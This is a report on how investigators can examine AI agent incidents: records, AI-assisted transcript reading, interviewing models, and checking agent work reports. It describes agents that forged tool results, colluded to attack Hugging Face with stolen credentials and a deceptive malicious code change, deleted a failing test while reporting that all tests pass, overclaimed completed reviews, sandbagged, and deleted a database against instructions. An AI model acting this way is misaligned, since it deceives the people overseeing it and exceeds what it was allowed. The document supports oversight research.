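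The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times. The panel estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, and spaced the steps in between evenly. To test the method, it hid known times and predicted them from neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough for tracing the general course of the attack, but risky for deciding which agent had an idea first. In one search, the panel found an apparent instance of record tampering dated before the board existed. It concluded that the transcript was out of order, the time was wrong, or there had been no tampering.

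### Records the agents could write to

A complete set of records can still contain false entries. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool results that the agents had altered. The alterations the panel found were small tests and easy to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler ones, since a successful forgery would leave no trace in the transcript. Its automated search also missed some known cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board.

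Wijk and colleagues argue that extensive forgery is unlikely. They would have expected to see attempts of intermediate quality, because there is a wide gap between crude tests and changes that erase all evidence of themselves. They also found no messages in which agents announced that they had made such untraceable changes, though they did not look thoroughly. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same records whose authenticity is in question.

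A similar doubt applies to the board, because OpenAI copied it only after the agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that ran it. The panel thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board much, since every deletion attempt the panel saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try.

A panel therefore needs at least some records that the system under review could not write to. In the incident, agents often edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts the panel read, which a separate mechanism had recorded. A developer could go further by sending every tool call and result, as it happens, to a separate machine where entries can be added but not changed. No agent should hold a login for that machine. At OpenAI, many research runs had shared a single credential for the software store.

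The victim's logs may be unreliable too. OpenAI reports that its agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines, so reviewers would have some reason to doubt a log stored only on that machine.

If no protected record exists, a panel can still compare the records kept by separate systems. It might draw 100 tool results at random from the transcripts and look for each in the logs of the server that should have produced it. The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how many false results could remain. In the invoicing case, the agent's transcript may contain a result showing that all tests passed. If the company has a build server that runs the tests separately, the panel can check its log to see whether they did.

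### Using an AI model to read the records

Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work. The panel therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model had taken part in the attack.

Sol agents, often directing further agents, searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. Sol explained each relevant passage and scored its importance from one to five. Other Sol agents then read the highest-scoring passages and some random ones, and wrote summaries. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

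Sol made errors that the panel did not catch for some time. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and in another task it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the agents' point of view, which distorted some of its summaries. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the panel asked another Sol agent to review the episode, it replied that the first summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

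Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. They noticed no instance of this, but were not confident they would have. Sol had worked with other agents on things it knew were forbidden, and the researchers worried that reading about such collusion might encourage it to collude again.

These weaknesses affect one of the panel's main findings, that the agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn about the scorer. Sol labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It marked 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. The panel did not have time to check these labels closely, and believed that the two motives were often hard to separate. There is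 good evidence that both motives were common, because the agents expressed them in their own words, but it is less certain which was the more important.

### Checking the AI reader

Human spot checks can catch some of the AI's errors, and the panel made many. But if people check only the passages that the AI selects, they will find its false alarms and miss its omissions. In the search for agents that considered alerting a human, Sol returned ten cases, and the panel judged only three to six of them to be real. To find omissions, people have to read the passages that Sol rejected. If, for example, one passage in 100 contained the behaviour and Sol missed half of those, a reviewer would have to read about 200 rejected passages, on average, to find one omission. The reading is also slow, because the agents' messages and reasoning were hard to understand without a lot of context.

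A second model, from another developer, is less likely to share Sol's blind spots, and it has no conduct of its own to excuse because it took no part in the incident. Comparing its results with Sol's also gives a rough estimate of how many cases both have missed. Suppose Sol finds 90 altered transcripts, the other model finds 80, and 60 appear on both lists. The second model has found two thirds of Sol's cases. If it finds other cases equally well, its 80 are two thirds of the total, which would be 120. The two lists together contain 110, so about ten remain undiscovered. The true number will be higher if both models tend to miss the same subtle cases, as they may well do.

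A second full reading might cost as much as the first, which used about $400,000 of free credits. Confidentiality may be the greater obstacle. OpenAI allowed the panel to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, so it is unlikely to send more than a thousand raw transcripts to a competitor. A panel could instead run an openly available model on the developer's own machines, though that model might read the transcripts less well than the best commercial ones.

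Planted cases measure omissions more directly. Before the main search, the panel adds transcripts in which it already knows what happened, then counts how many the AI reader finds. If the reader finds 18 of 20, the estimated omission rate is 10 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 1 to 32 per cent. The panel discovered the tampering by the board's founder by accident, but it in effect served as a planted case, and Sol's search missed it.

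The main drawback is the work of making realistic examples. If the planted cases are cruder than the real conduct, the AI reader will find them too easily and the panel will overestimate the reader's ability. The panel must also leave the planted cases out of its final counts. But if a panel can do only one check beyond ordinary spot checks, planting cases is probably the best choice, because the result comes early enough to improve the search. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better work from Sol by changing its instructions as they went, and planted cases would have let them measure the improvement.

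## Questioning the AI system

A panel that holds the records can question the system and check its answers against them. An interview may lead the panel to a log that nobody had thought to request, or suggest an explanation that a rerun can test. The most extensive published interviews with AI models concern their welfare, meaning whether a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally and how it regards its treatment. None of these interviews investigates an incident, but the interviewers varied their questions and counted the answers, so the results show how a model responds to an examiner.

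### Published interviews with models

Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, interviewed Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. Anthropic included Eleos's summary in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. Eleos later interviewed Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026. That card also covers Anthropic's own interviews and an assessment by an outside psychiatrist.

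Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them. It promised to do so in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), after a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6. It described the first full case in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

| Model | Interviewer | Number of interviews | Main conclusion | What the answers could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
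| Claude Opus 4 | Eleos | No figure | Unsure whether it has experiences; rates its welfare as positive if it has any | Whether models can genuinely report their internal states |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Eleos | 259 by hand, on two pre-release versions | Less suggestible than Opus 4; hedges heavily | What the model would choose: stated preferences among harmless tasks predicted choices only weakly |
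| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6, as an automated interviewer | About 850, roughly 50 on each of 17 topics | No strong concern about any part of its situation | An informed view, since neither model had extra information about the real situation |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic researchers | 3 | Broadly positive about its situation | Anthropic calls the reliability of all such self-reports highly uncertain |
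| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | A psychiatrist | About 20 hours, in half-hour sessions | A "relatively healthy neurotic organization" | How the model would behave in real use |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | No figure | Sonnet 3.6 was neutral about retirement; Opus 3 was "at peace" and wanted to go on writing | A view free of bias from the setting, or from the model's trust in the company |

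Eleos's most important finding for a conduct panel is that Mythos Preview's stated preferences did not match its choices. The model tended to report that it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. In its own experiment with 3,600 tasks, Anthropic found that the model's choices favoured difficult tasks more strongly than those of the earlier models it tested. The teams used different tests, which may explain the disagreement. A panel should still be cautious about describing a model's habits from its own account, or from a single test of its behaviour. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) also compares what models say they prefer with what they choose, and checks whether their answers stay consistent across equivalent wordings.

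Anyone relying on a detail of the Eleos work should check it against Eleos's own report, because Anthropic has corrected the card's account of the findings to match the latest version.

The psychiatrist's conclusions go further than the method allows. The psychiatrist inferred from the model's apparently stable personality that it was likely to judge its own behaviour accurately, even under internal conflict, but did not compare its accounts with records of what it had done. A follow-up test used 475 short prompts, 400 of which aimed to provoke a psychological defence such as denial. Mythos Preview responded defensively in 2 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for Opus 4, but another Claude model did the scoring. The psychiatrist also observed that Claude was "hyper-attuned" to the therapist's every word. This should worry examiners because such a model may pick up on the answer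 they hope for.

The retirement interview with Opus 3 contains a small example of a leading question. When asked about its preferences, the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic then suggested a blog, and the model agreed enthusiastically, so the specific idea came from the interviewer. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports criticism that such exercises blur philosophical caution with marketing. It matters little whether the model really wanted a blog, but an inquiry that mistook agreement with a suggestion for a volunteered statement could reach a false finding.

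Robert Long, who runs Eleos, accepts that people should treat such answers with some skepticism. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* reports that he still thinks asking is worthwhile, partly because the answers may become more meaningful as models improve. A conduct panel has a simpler reason to ask, which is that it can check many of the answers.

### How the questioner changes the answer

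Models tend to agree with whoever is questioning them. To measure this, Anthropic ran two sets of interviews with Mythos Preview, steering it towards positive feelings about its situation in one and negative feelings in the other, and compared how it rated its feelings in each. The interviewers swayed Mythos Preview somewhat, though it usually kept its core position and objected when the bias became obvious. Interviewers swayed earlier models more easily, particularly Opus 4 and 4.1.

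The improvement may not continue with every release. According to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's welfare assessments, the later Claude Opus 4.8 behaved very differently with different people, even more than previous models did, partly because of the context and how they interacted with it. A panel therefore has to measure suggestibility in the model it is questioning. It should include factual questions in that test, because a model that resists suggestions about its feelings may not resist them about a deleted file.

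Training also leaves models with stock answers. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 varied questions about its circumstances, 54 per cent of the replies began with "This is a question I". Mythos Preview varied its wording more, with no five-word sequence appearing in more than 8 per cent of its replies. But a model can express a trained position in different words each time. Mythos Preview frequently said it was uncertain about its experiences. Anthropic studied these statements using influence functions, which estimate which training examples contributed most to an output, and often traced them to training data about Claude's character, including material on that same uncertainty.

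Different developers' models also have different stock answers. Scientific American reported that most chatbots will deny being conscious, while Claude 4 expressed uncertainty. The difference probably reflects the companies' training more than the models' inner lives. In an inquiry, "I should have consulted the engineer first" may also be a stock answer that comes from training.

A model may also adopt a role that the question suggests. In the 2025 interviews with Opus 4, Eleos found that small changes in prompting could produce opposite stances. Anthropic quotes the model claiming "I am a person" in one setting and "We're sophisticated pattern-matching systems, not conscious beings" in another. Long told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that Claude tended to describe loneliness between conversations. Since a chat model does not run between conversations, the description probably comes from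 human writing about being alone.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI system is play-acting when it claims to have experiences or when it denies having them. *The State of AI Consciousness Research* describes a 2025 experiment in which Cameron Berg and colleagues prompted models to attend only to their own processing. When the researchers suppressed deception inside the models, the models' reports of experience grew stronger, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the reports were play-acting. The result shows that a denial needs as much scrutiny as a claim, but it does not show that the reports are true, because suppressing part of a model may change its output for other reasons. A panel can at least avoid questions that read like a cross-examination, since the model may well respond by playing a guilty suspect.

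Telling a model who is asking can affect its answer as much as the question itself. Anthropic asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as the company making a change the model had wanted or the model saving a user several hours of work. When the question did not mention who was asking, Mythos Preview chose the change 59 per cent of the time. When the question began "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team", the share rose to 83 per cent. (The card also gives this figure as 91 per cent, but the comparison with other models suggests that 83 is right.) The same opening raised the share for Opus 4.6 from 47 to 80 per cent, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 40 to 45.

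In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a model's answers in an obvious welfare assessment might be very different in another context. These figures support his objection. A conduct panel has the same problem, since a model that reads "We are investigating an incident" may answer differently from one that believes a colleague is asking. Evaluation awareness makes this harder, because a model may guess the audience even if nobody states it.

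### What carries over from interviewing people

Police in England and Wales use an interviewing model called PEACE, which stands for preparation and planning, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. The interviewer asks for a free account, clarifies it, and only then challenges it. *Psychology of Investigative Interviewing* (2023), a review of the field, finds that PEACE appears to work better than unstructured or coercive interviews. The *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021), known as the Méndez Principles after a former UN Special Rapporteur on torture, set out the research behind this approach and apply it to police, military and intelligence interviews.

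The rule against leading questions in interviews with people also applies to questioning an AI system. The Méndez Principles warn that such questions contaminate a person's memory and make false confessions more likely. A suggestion has a comparable effect in a session with a model, because everything already in the session can influence what the model writes next. Nobody can restore a witness's memory, but a panel can discard the session and start again with an unaffected copy of the model. The panel can therefore put leading questions to separate copies on purpose, to measure how easily the model yields to suggestion, but it should not count the resulting admissions as evidence of what happened.

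The advice against seeking a confession also applies, though here the weakness is the interviewer's. According to the Principles, interviewers who set out to get a confession interpret what they hear as confirming guilt, and may then misread the physical evidence too. A panel can guard against this by fixing its questions and scoring rules in advance, and by using scorers who do not know which explanation the panel favours.

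In another technique, the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer first obtains a free account, then asks questions that would bring out any innocent explanation, and only then discloses the evidence. A guilty person who doesn't know about a fingerprint may deny having been in the room, which is useful because the fingerprint contradicts the denial. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprint first, the person can invent a visit to explain it.

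The technique works with a model only if the model cannot see the evidence. A copy given the whole transcript can already see the deletion, but the panel can still withhold the build server's log until the copy has given its account. Anthropic did the reverse in its three informed interviews, giving Mythos Preview internal documents and a draft of the welfare report. The model mostly agreed with the draft's findings, though it objected to the description of its hedging as excessive. Showing a model the findings is a good way to collect objections, but its agreement then adds little support for them.

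People are also poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner. The Principles describe body language and emotional responses as unreliable signs of deception and warn that training people to read them does not make them reliable. A model has no body language, but an examiner may still treat a fluent apology as honesty or a hedge as evasion. Model training commonly produces both, so scorers should judge what an answer claims and ignore its tone.

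Rapport matters less with a model than with a person. For interviews with people, the Principles recommend trust and genuine empathy, which make cooperation easier. A warm introduction to a model mainly changes who the model is told it is talking to and suggests a role. However, Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers may depend on whether it believes the interview is legitimate. A short, truthful introduction, worded the same way each time, addresses this as well as anything can.

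A panel interviewing many copies of a model does not have to allow for tiredness, because the thirtieth copy starts in the same state as the first. A very long session can still change how a model answers.

Mentioning consequences may affect a model's answers even though it cannot fear prison. Anthropic reports that in fictional tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. The panel should therefore not suggest that an answer will decide whether the model stays in service. It should also avoid offering leniency, which the Principles list among the tactics that increase false confessions.

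### Preparing the interview

The panel must first establish which model it is questioning. Developers update models, and two versions with the same public name may answer differently. Eleos first interviewed an unfinished version of Opus 4, then checked its findings on the final one. If the version involved in the incident is unavailable, the panel is questioning a different model and should report this beside every answer.

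The model's settings also affect its answers. They include the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation), the tools it can use, how much reasoning it may do, and the sampling temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. When the panel resumes a session, it should keep the settings of the original run. Lowering the temperature, for example, would make the answers look more consistent without making them more accurate.

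The reviewer then chooses between resuming the original session and questioning a fresh copy. A resumed copy receives the stored transcript and continues from where the run ended. It can read the instruction, the failed repairs and the deletion, as well as the chain of thought if the developer has kept it in the session, but it has no other access to the event. If the recorded text doesn't contain the reason for the deletion, the copy has to infer it, just as a reviewer would. It may also favor answers consistent with what it has already written, such as its last statement in the invoicing case, "All tests pass."

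A fresh copy without the transcript is a useful comparison because it has no information about the run. If 20 of 30 such copies "admit" deleting a test they have never seen, an admission from a resumed copy is very weak evidence that the deletion happened.

The panel can also show the transcript to a fresh copy of the system. Anthropic gave Opus 4 transcripts of long conversations between two copies of itself. The model professed surprise at the content but claimed to recognise much of it. It was responding as a fairly sympathetic reader. A panel can test for this sympathy by telling some copies that the transcript is their own work and others that it is another system's, then comparing how harshly they judge it.

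The resumed copy is the better choice for an account of the incident, because it has the most information and is in the same position as the agent was when it reported to the engineer. But nobody knows how much a long run affects its answers. In *Dillon Plunkett*, a page from the research training programme MATS, Eleos's chief scientist lists as an open question how self-reports change after extended reasoning, or as a model's persona drifts in a long conversation. A panel should therefore question both kinds of copy and report their answers separately.

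### Asking the questions

A panel could run the interview in the following order.

1. Write the questions, the scoring rules and the number of copies into a plan before the first session. If the panel adds questions later, it should mark them as additions.
2. Ask each resumed copy for a free account, for example "Describe what you did in this run, in order." What the copy leaves out is informative only if nobody has prompted it.
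3. Narrow the questions gradually. "What happened to the rounding test?" comes before "Did you delete it?", because the closed question tells the copy what the panel suspects.
4. Ask what else could explain the missing test, then show the copy the outside record and ask it to account for any conflict with its story.
5. Repeat the interview with new copies, at least three wordings and more than one stated audience. If a question offers options, change their order.
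6. Mix in questions whose true answer the panel knows. Some should concern events that did happen, and others a file that never existed or a run in which the agent repaired the code properly.
7. Store every answer in full, including refusals and replies that break off, with the exact prompt that produced it.

It is safest to ask each line of questions in a new session. If one copy answers a question about the rounding test and then another about its message to the engineer, the second answer may match the first without being accurate.

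A panel can borrow Anthropic's measure of stability. Anthropic asked each question in its choice experiment 30 times, varying the wording and the order of options, and counted how often the model's answer differed from its majority answer. Mythos Preview's did so 8 per cent of the time, and every model tested stayed below 24 per cent. The measure covers changes of wording within one stated audience, so Mythos Preview's low figure is compatible with the large shift in its answers when the question named the welfare team.

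Thirty copies per wording is a reasonable minimum. If one copy in ten gives a particular answer, the chance that none of 30 copies gives it is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. Three interviews are far too few. In Anthropic's three informed sessions, Mythos Preview's estimates of the probability that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake, ranged from 5 to 40 per cent, so someone who ran only one session could have published either figure.

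An AI interviewer makes hundreds of sessions practical, but its questions reflect another model's habits. In Anthropic's automated interviews, both parties were Claude models, which may share assumptions that would go unchallenged. A panel could use a fixed script for the opening questions, let the AI interviewer choose only the follow-ups, and have people read a random sample of the sessions.

The instruction to keep every answer matters more in a conduct review than in a welfare study. Anthropic presented only opinions that appeared in most of its automated interviews. This prevents a one-off answer from being reported as a main finding, but it also removes rare answers that might be true. If one copy in 50 mentions a second deleted test, the panel can record the answer as rare, but it should still look for that test in the version history.

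### Ninety answers from one model

Suppose a panel resumes 90 copies from the end of the deleted-test run and asks each copy one of three questions. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Copies that admit the deletion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "You deleted the rounding test to get a pass, didn't you?" | 27 of 30 | 90 per cent |
| "Did you complete the repair as the engineer asked?" | 6 of 30 | 20 per cent |
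| "Describe what you did to make the tests pass." | 2 of 30 | 7 per cent |

Adding the rows gives 35 admissions in 90, or 39 per cent. If the panel treated the 90 answers as independent, it would calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 29 to 49 per cent. None of the three questions produced a share in that range. The average also depends on which questions the panel chose. If it had replaced the open question with a second leading one that also drew 27 admissions, the total would have been 60 in 90, or 67 per cent.

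The panel should therefore report the full range, from 7 to 90 per cent, because the first row alone would suggest that the model confesses readily, and the third alone that it conceals. The version history already proves the deletion, so the panel does not need the model to confirm it. The panel has learned that an engineer who asked this model an ordinary question about its work would rarely hear about the missing test.

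The panel still needs a comparison for the 27 admissions, which it can get by asking the same leading question about a run in which the agent deleted nothing. If 25 of 30 copies admit to a deletion there too, an admission is only 27/25, or 1.08, times as likely when the model did delete the test, so it is very weak evidence. If only one copy in 30 admits to it, the ratio is 27, and the question is quite informative.

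By a standard formula from survey statistics, *n* answers in groups of *m* carry about as much information about the average as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. Here *n* is 90, *m* is 30, and the counts in the table give a ρ of about 0.65, so the 90 answers are equivalent to 90 / (1 + 29 × 0.65), or between four and five, independent ones. This estimate is rough because there are only three wordings, but it shows that ten new wordings would be more useful than hundreds more answers to the old ones.

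Even that calculation gives the copies' agreement too much weight, because it corrects only for the shared wording and not for the copies' shared training. If the model learned in training to describe any test it removes as obsolete, nine thousand copies will repeat the claim. To find out whether the test was obsolete, the panel has to look at the invoicing code or ask the accounts department.

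## Checking what the system says it did

The interviews give the panel one or more accounts of what the system did, and the panel should check each account one claim at a time. A general verdict such as "broadly accurate" is of little use, because an account can be right about most details and still be wrong about the one that matters.

### Comparing an account with the records

1. Split the account into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own. "I fixed the rounding and all tests pass" contains two.
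2. For each claim, find the record that would show whether it is true, preferably one the system could not edit.
3. Mark the claim as confirmed, contradicted or uncheckable.
4. Publish all three counts, together with the list of claims.

Suppose a resumed copy of the invoicing agent gives this account: "The rounding test was failing. I changed the rounding code twice, and the second change fixed it. The test was obsolete, so I removed it. All remaining tests pass."

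| Claim | Record | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The rounding test was failing | The build server's log from before the run | Confirmed |
| The agent changed the rounding code twice | The version history | Confirmed |
| The second change fixed the rounding | The original test still fails on the final code | Contradicted |
| The test was obsolete | The accounts department still relies on it | Contradicted |
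| The agent removed it because it was obsolete | The chain of thought fits more than one reason | Uncheckable |
| All remaining tests pass | The build server's log from after the run | Confirmed |

The panel would report three claims confirmed, two contradicted and one uncheckable. If it left out the uncheckable claim, it could say that 60 per cent of the account was accurate, and readers would not learn that the agent's reason for the deletion is unverified. The counts also depend on how finely the panel divides the account into claims. Adding three trivial but true claims, such as which file the agent opened first, would raise the confirmed share from a half to two thirds. The panel should therefore publish the list of claims and say which ones matter.

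Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, applied much the same three marks to reports from real programming sessions. They called a claim unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it clearly went beyond what they showed. In one part of the study, 56 of 395 disputed claims, about 14 per cent, could not be resolved from the records.

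Such marking needs rules for claims based on ordinary inferences. In one session, the agent reported that installing software had created a file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded, but nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file, whereas their automated checker rejected it. Either rule is defensible, but the panel should choose one before it starts marking.

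A record also has to be about the same thing as the claim. One agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but for the previous version, and the new one had not yet started.

The final state of the files may not be enough to check the system's account either. *Module shadowing* means giving a file the same name as a standard software component, so that a program loads the file by mistake. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), code planted this way left a marker file whenever it ran, but some agents deleted or overwrote the marker. Only a separate history of the file system showed what had happened. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for software tests, in which the host computer logs every file change and reruns the original tests on the finished code.

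Checking claims does not reveal what an account leaves out. If the panel simply counts confirmed claims, the agent's original message to the engineer, "All tests pass", gets a perfect score, because the build log confirms its only claim. The panel should therefore also list the important events in the records and note whether the account mentions each one.

When an agent's report contradicts the log of its tool calls, the agent's plan can help explain why. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reduces all three to the same six types of action and compares them. If a claimed test run appears in the plan but not in the log, the agent may have reported what it intended to do.

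### How often accounts and acts diverge

Researchers had seen the problem before agents were in wide use. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 model goals that conflicted with its developers' wishes, then questioned it about what it had done. When o1 had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, examined an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool to do so. When users pressed it, it sometimes claimed to have used its own laptop.

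OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. But Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that the problem has persisted in newer models. They asked twelve current models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to read in full, and compared the final reports with the tool calls. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

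The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. Of the reports on these runs, 52.8 per cent claimed that the review was complete, 27.5 per cent did not mention the unread files, and 19.6 per cent disclosed them. The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after its work on o3, misled the reader in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

The models misled readers in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59 per cent of its incomplete runs and mentioned the gap in all the others. Grok 4.6 made the false claim in only 10 per cent, but said nothing about the gap in 66 per cent. A panel that checked only explicit claims would judge Grok far more honest than Opus, although Grok misled readers more often.

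These reports also concealed missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. When agents were required to delegate some of the reading to other agents, they covered more files, but the remaining incomplete reports were no more honest. A panel that reviews a team of agents should therefore trace a claim back to the agent that did the work.

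The rates may be higher than in everyday use, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They also developed most of the tasks by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against it. Yang and colleagues sampled reports from ordinary work, and 162 of 435 (37 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim. The two studies measure different things, but together they leave little doubt that a panel should check an agent's report against the records.

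Few unfaithful claims in ordinary work are entirely made up. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after making real changes and passing real tests. One agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, but it had sent the work to the wrong place. A panel that checked only the tests would miss this error.

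Other experiments found fewer false reports. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and software six small programming tasks, three times each. Most combinations never claimed to have passed tests they had not run, never hid a destructive command, and never made changes while reporting almost nothing. Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, did one of these things in five of 18 runs. In a trial for *Truthgate*, a small Qwen model given impossible tasks never hid a failure in 36 runs. But an agent that makes no false report in 18 runs could still have a true rate as high as 15 per cent. Both experiments also used short tasks, and an agent has more to gain from claiming to have finished when the work is long and tedious. A panel should measure the rate for the model under review, on work like that in the incident.

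A panel should not treat an agent's disclosure of a problem as proof that the agent described it accurately. In the module shadowing experiment, 13 final reports mentioned the security problem, but three of them denied that the planted code had run. Separate logs showed that it had run two, six and 19 times in those cases.

Admissions of failure in ordinary work reports seem more dependable. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared reports by agents that had built or improved other agents with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all claiming completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial success. With so few reports, the true error rate for such admissions could be as high as 13 per cent, but the difference makes sense because an agent rarely gains from inventing a failure that the records would disprove.

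An AI model can do much of the checking, especially if the panel tells it what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60 per cent of those the researchers had identified. When they also gave it their list of common errors and had it check each claim in turn, it found 87 per cent, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

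### Training models to confess

Developers have also tried to make models report their own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model completes its task and is then told to write a separate "confession". The model lists the instructions it should have followed, including implied ones, judges whether it followed each, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the task. A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and receives an additional reward for admitting it.

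Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way to earn this second reward. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the scorer with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also trick the scorer half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the scorer accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting it earns more reward on average than denying it.

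OpenAI tested this by training a model to write sentences of particular lengths, using a scorer that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the scorer by adding false word counts. The same scorer judged the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

The argument works best when the evidence is easy to check, as it is for a word count. A scorer can verify an admission by looking at the one thing the model points to, but to verify a statement that nothing went wrong, it has to examine the whole answer, which it may be unable to do for difficult work. A model that learned which violations scorers overlook could earn its reward by confessing only to the others.

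In tests designed to provoke misconduct, OpenAI's model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those without violations, so the model failed to confess to a larger share of its violations. If it broke its instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22 per cent of its violations. OpenAI says that most of these failures came from real confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. It calls the method a proof of concept, which it had not tried at large scale, and stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

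Barak and colleagues reported results from a newer training run in January 2026. After training, the model was more likely to state plainly that its misconduct had made it fail an instruction, rather than say it was unsure. However, it seemed to do worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In that test, the model read that its developer would not release it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but for a panel the omitted motive could be the most important part of the confession. They also warn that a model may answer honestly only what somebody thinks to ask.

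A model may also be honest only when it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied models from OpenAI's o3 line at different stages of training. The researchers led them to believe either that their grader rewarded honesty or that it rewarded finishing the task even by dishonest means. The later model broke promises in 9 per cent of cases when it believed honesty was rewarded, and far more often when it believed dishonest task completion was. The earlier model's behaviour changed little. A model's frank confession in a setting built for confessions is therefore weak evidence that its ordinary reports are honest.

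Other methods are meant to separate honest reporting from the model's normal work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a component that is active only during the report, so training it for honesty cannot change how the model does its task. If a developer offers a panel any such reporting mode, the panel should test it on runs whose facts it already knows. These should include runs in which nothing went wrong, because the 4.4 per cent figure does not cover false confessions.

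### Explanations of a deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the agent, even though he had told it to make no changes. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he managed to. News reports widely repeated the remark about panic, and many readers took it as an explanation.

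The statement about restoring the data was checkable, and it was false. No log records a state like panic, so the statement about it could not be checked. One would also expect that kind of answer whatever the real cause, because models learn from human writing, in which people often blame panic for a rash act, and an upset user was asking for a reason.

A model can write such an explanation without remembering the cause. Like a resumed copy of the invoicing agent, it can infer a plausible reason from the text of the session, even if that text does not show the real cause, such as a misread command or a habit from training.

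Barak and colleagues point out a possible exception. A model that continues in the same session has access to both the text and the internal states it computed while acting, which might contain reasoning it never wrote down. The researchers have not yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own transcripts than on those of other models. If models do, a resumed copy with the complete original session would be a better source than a fresh copy. Even then, the model might not report a cause it had access to.

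A panel can still use an explanation by checking the parts that can be checked. It can't check "I panicked" against the log, but if the agent had written that an error message led it to believe the database was empty, the panel could search the log for that message.

### Lie detectors

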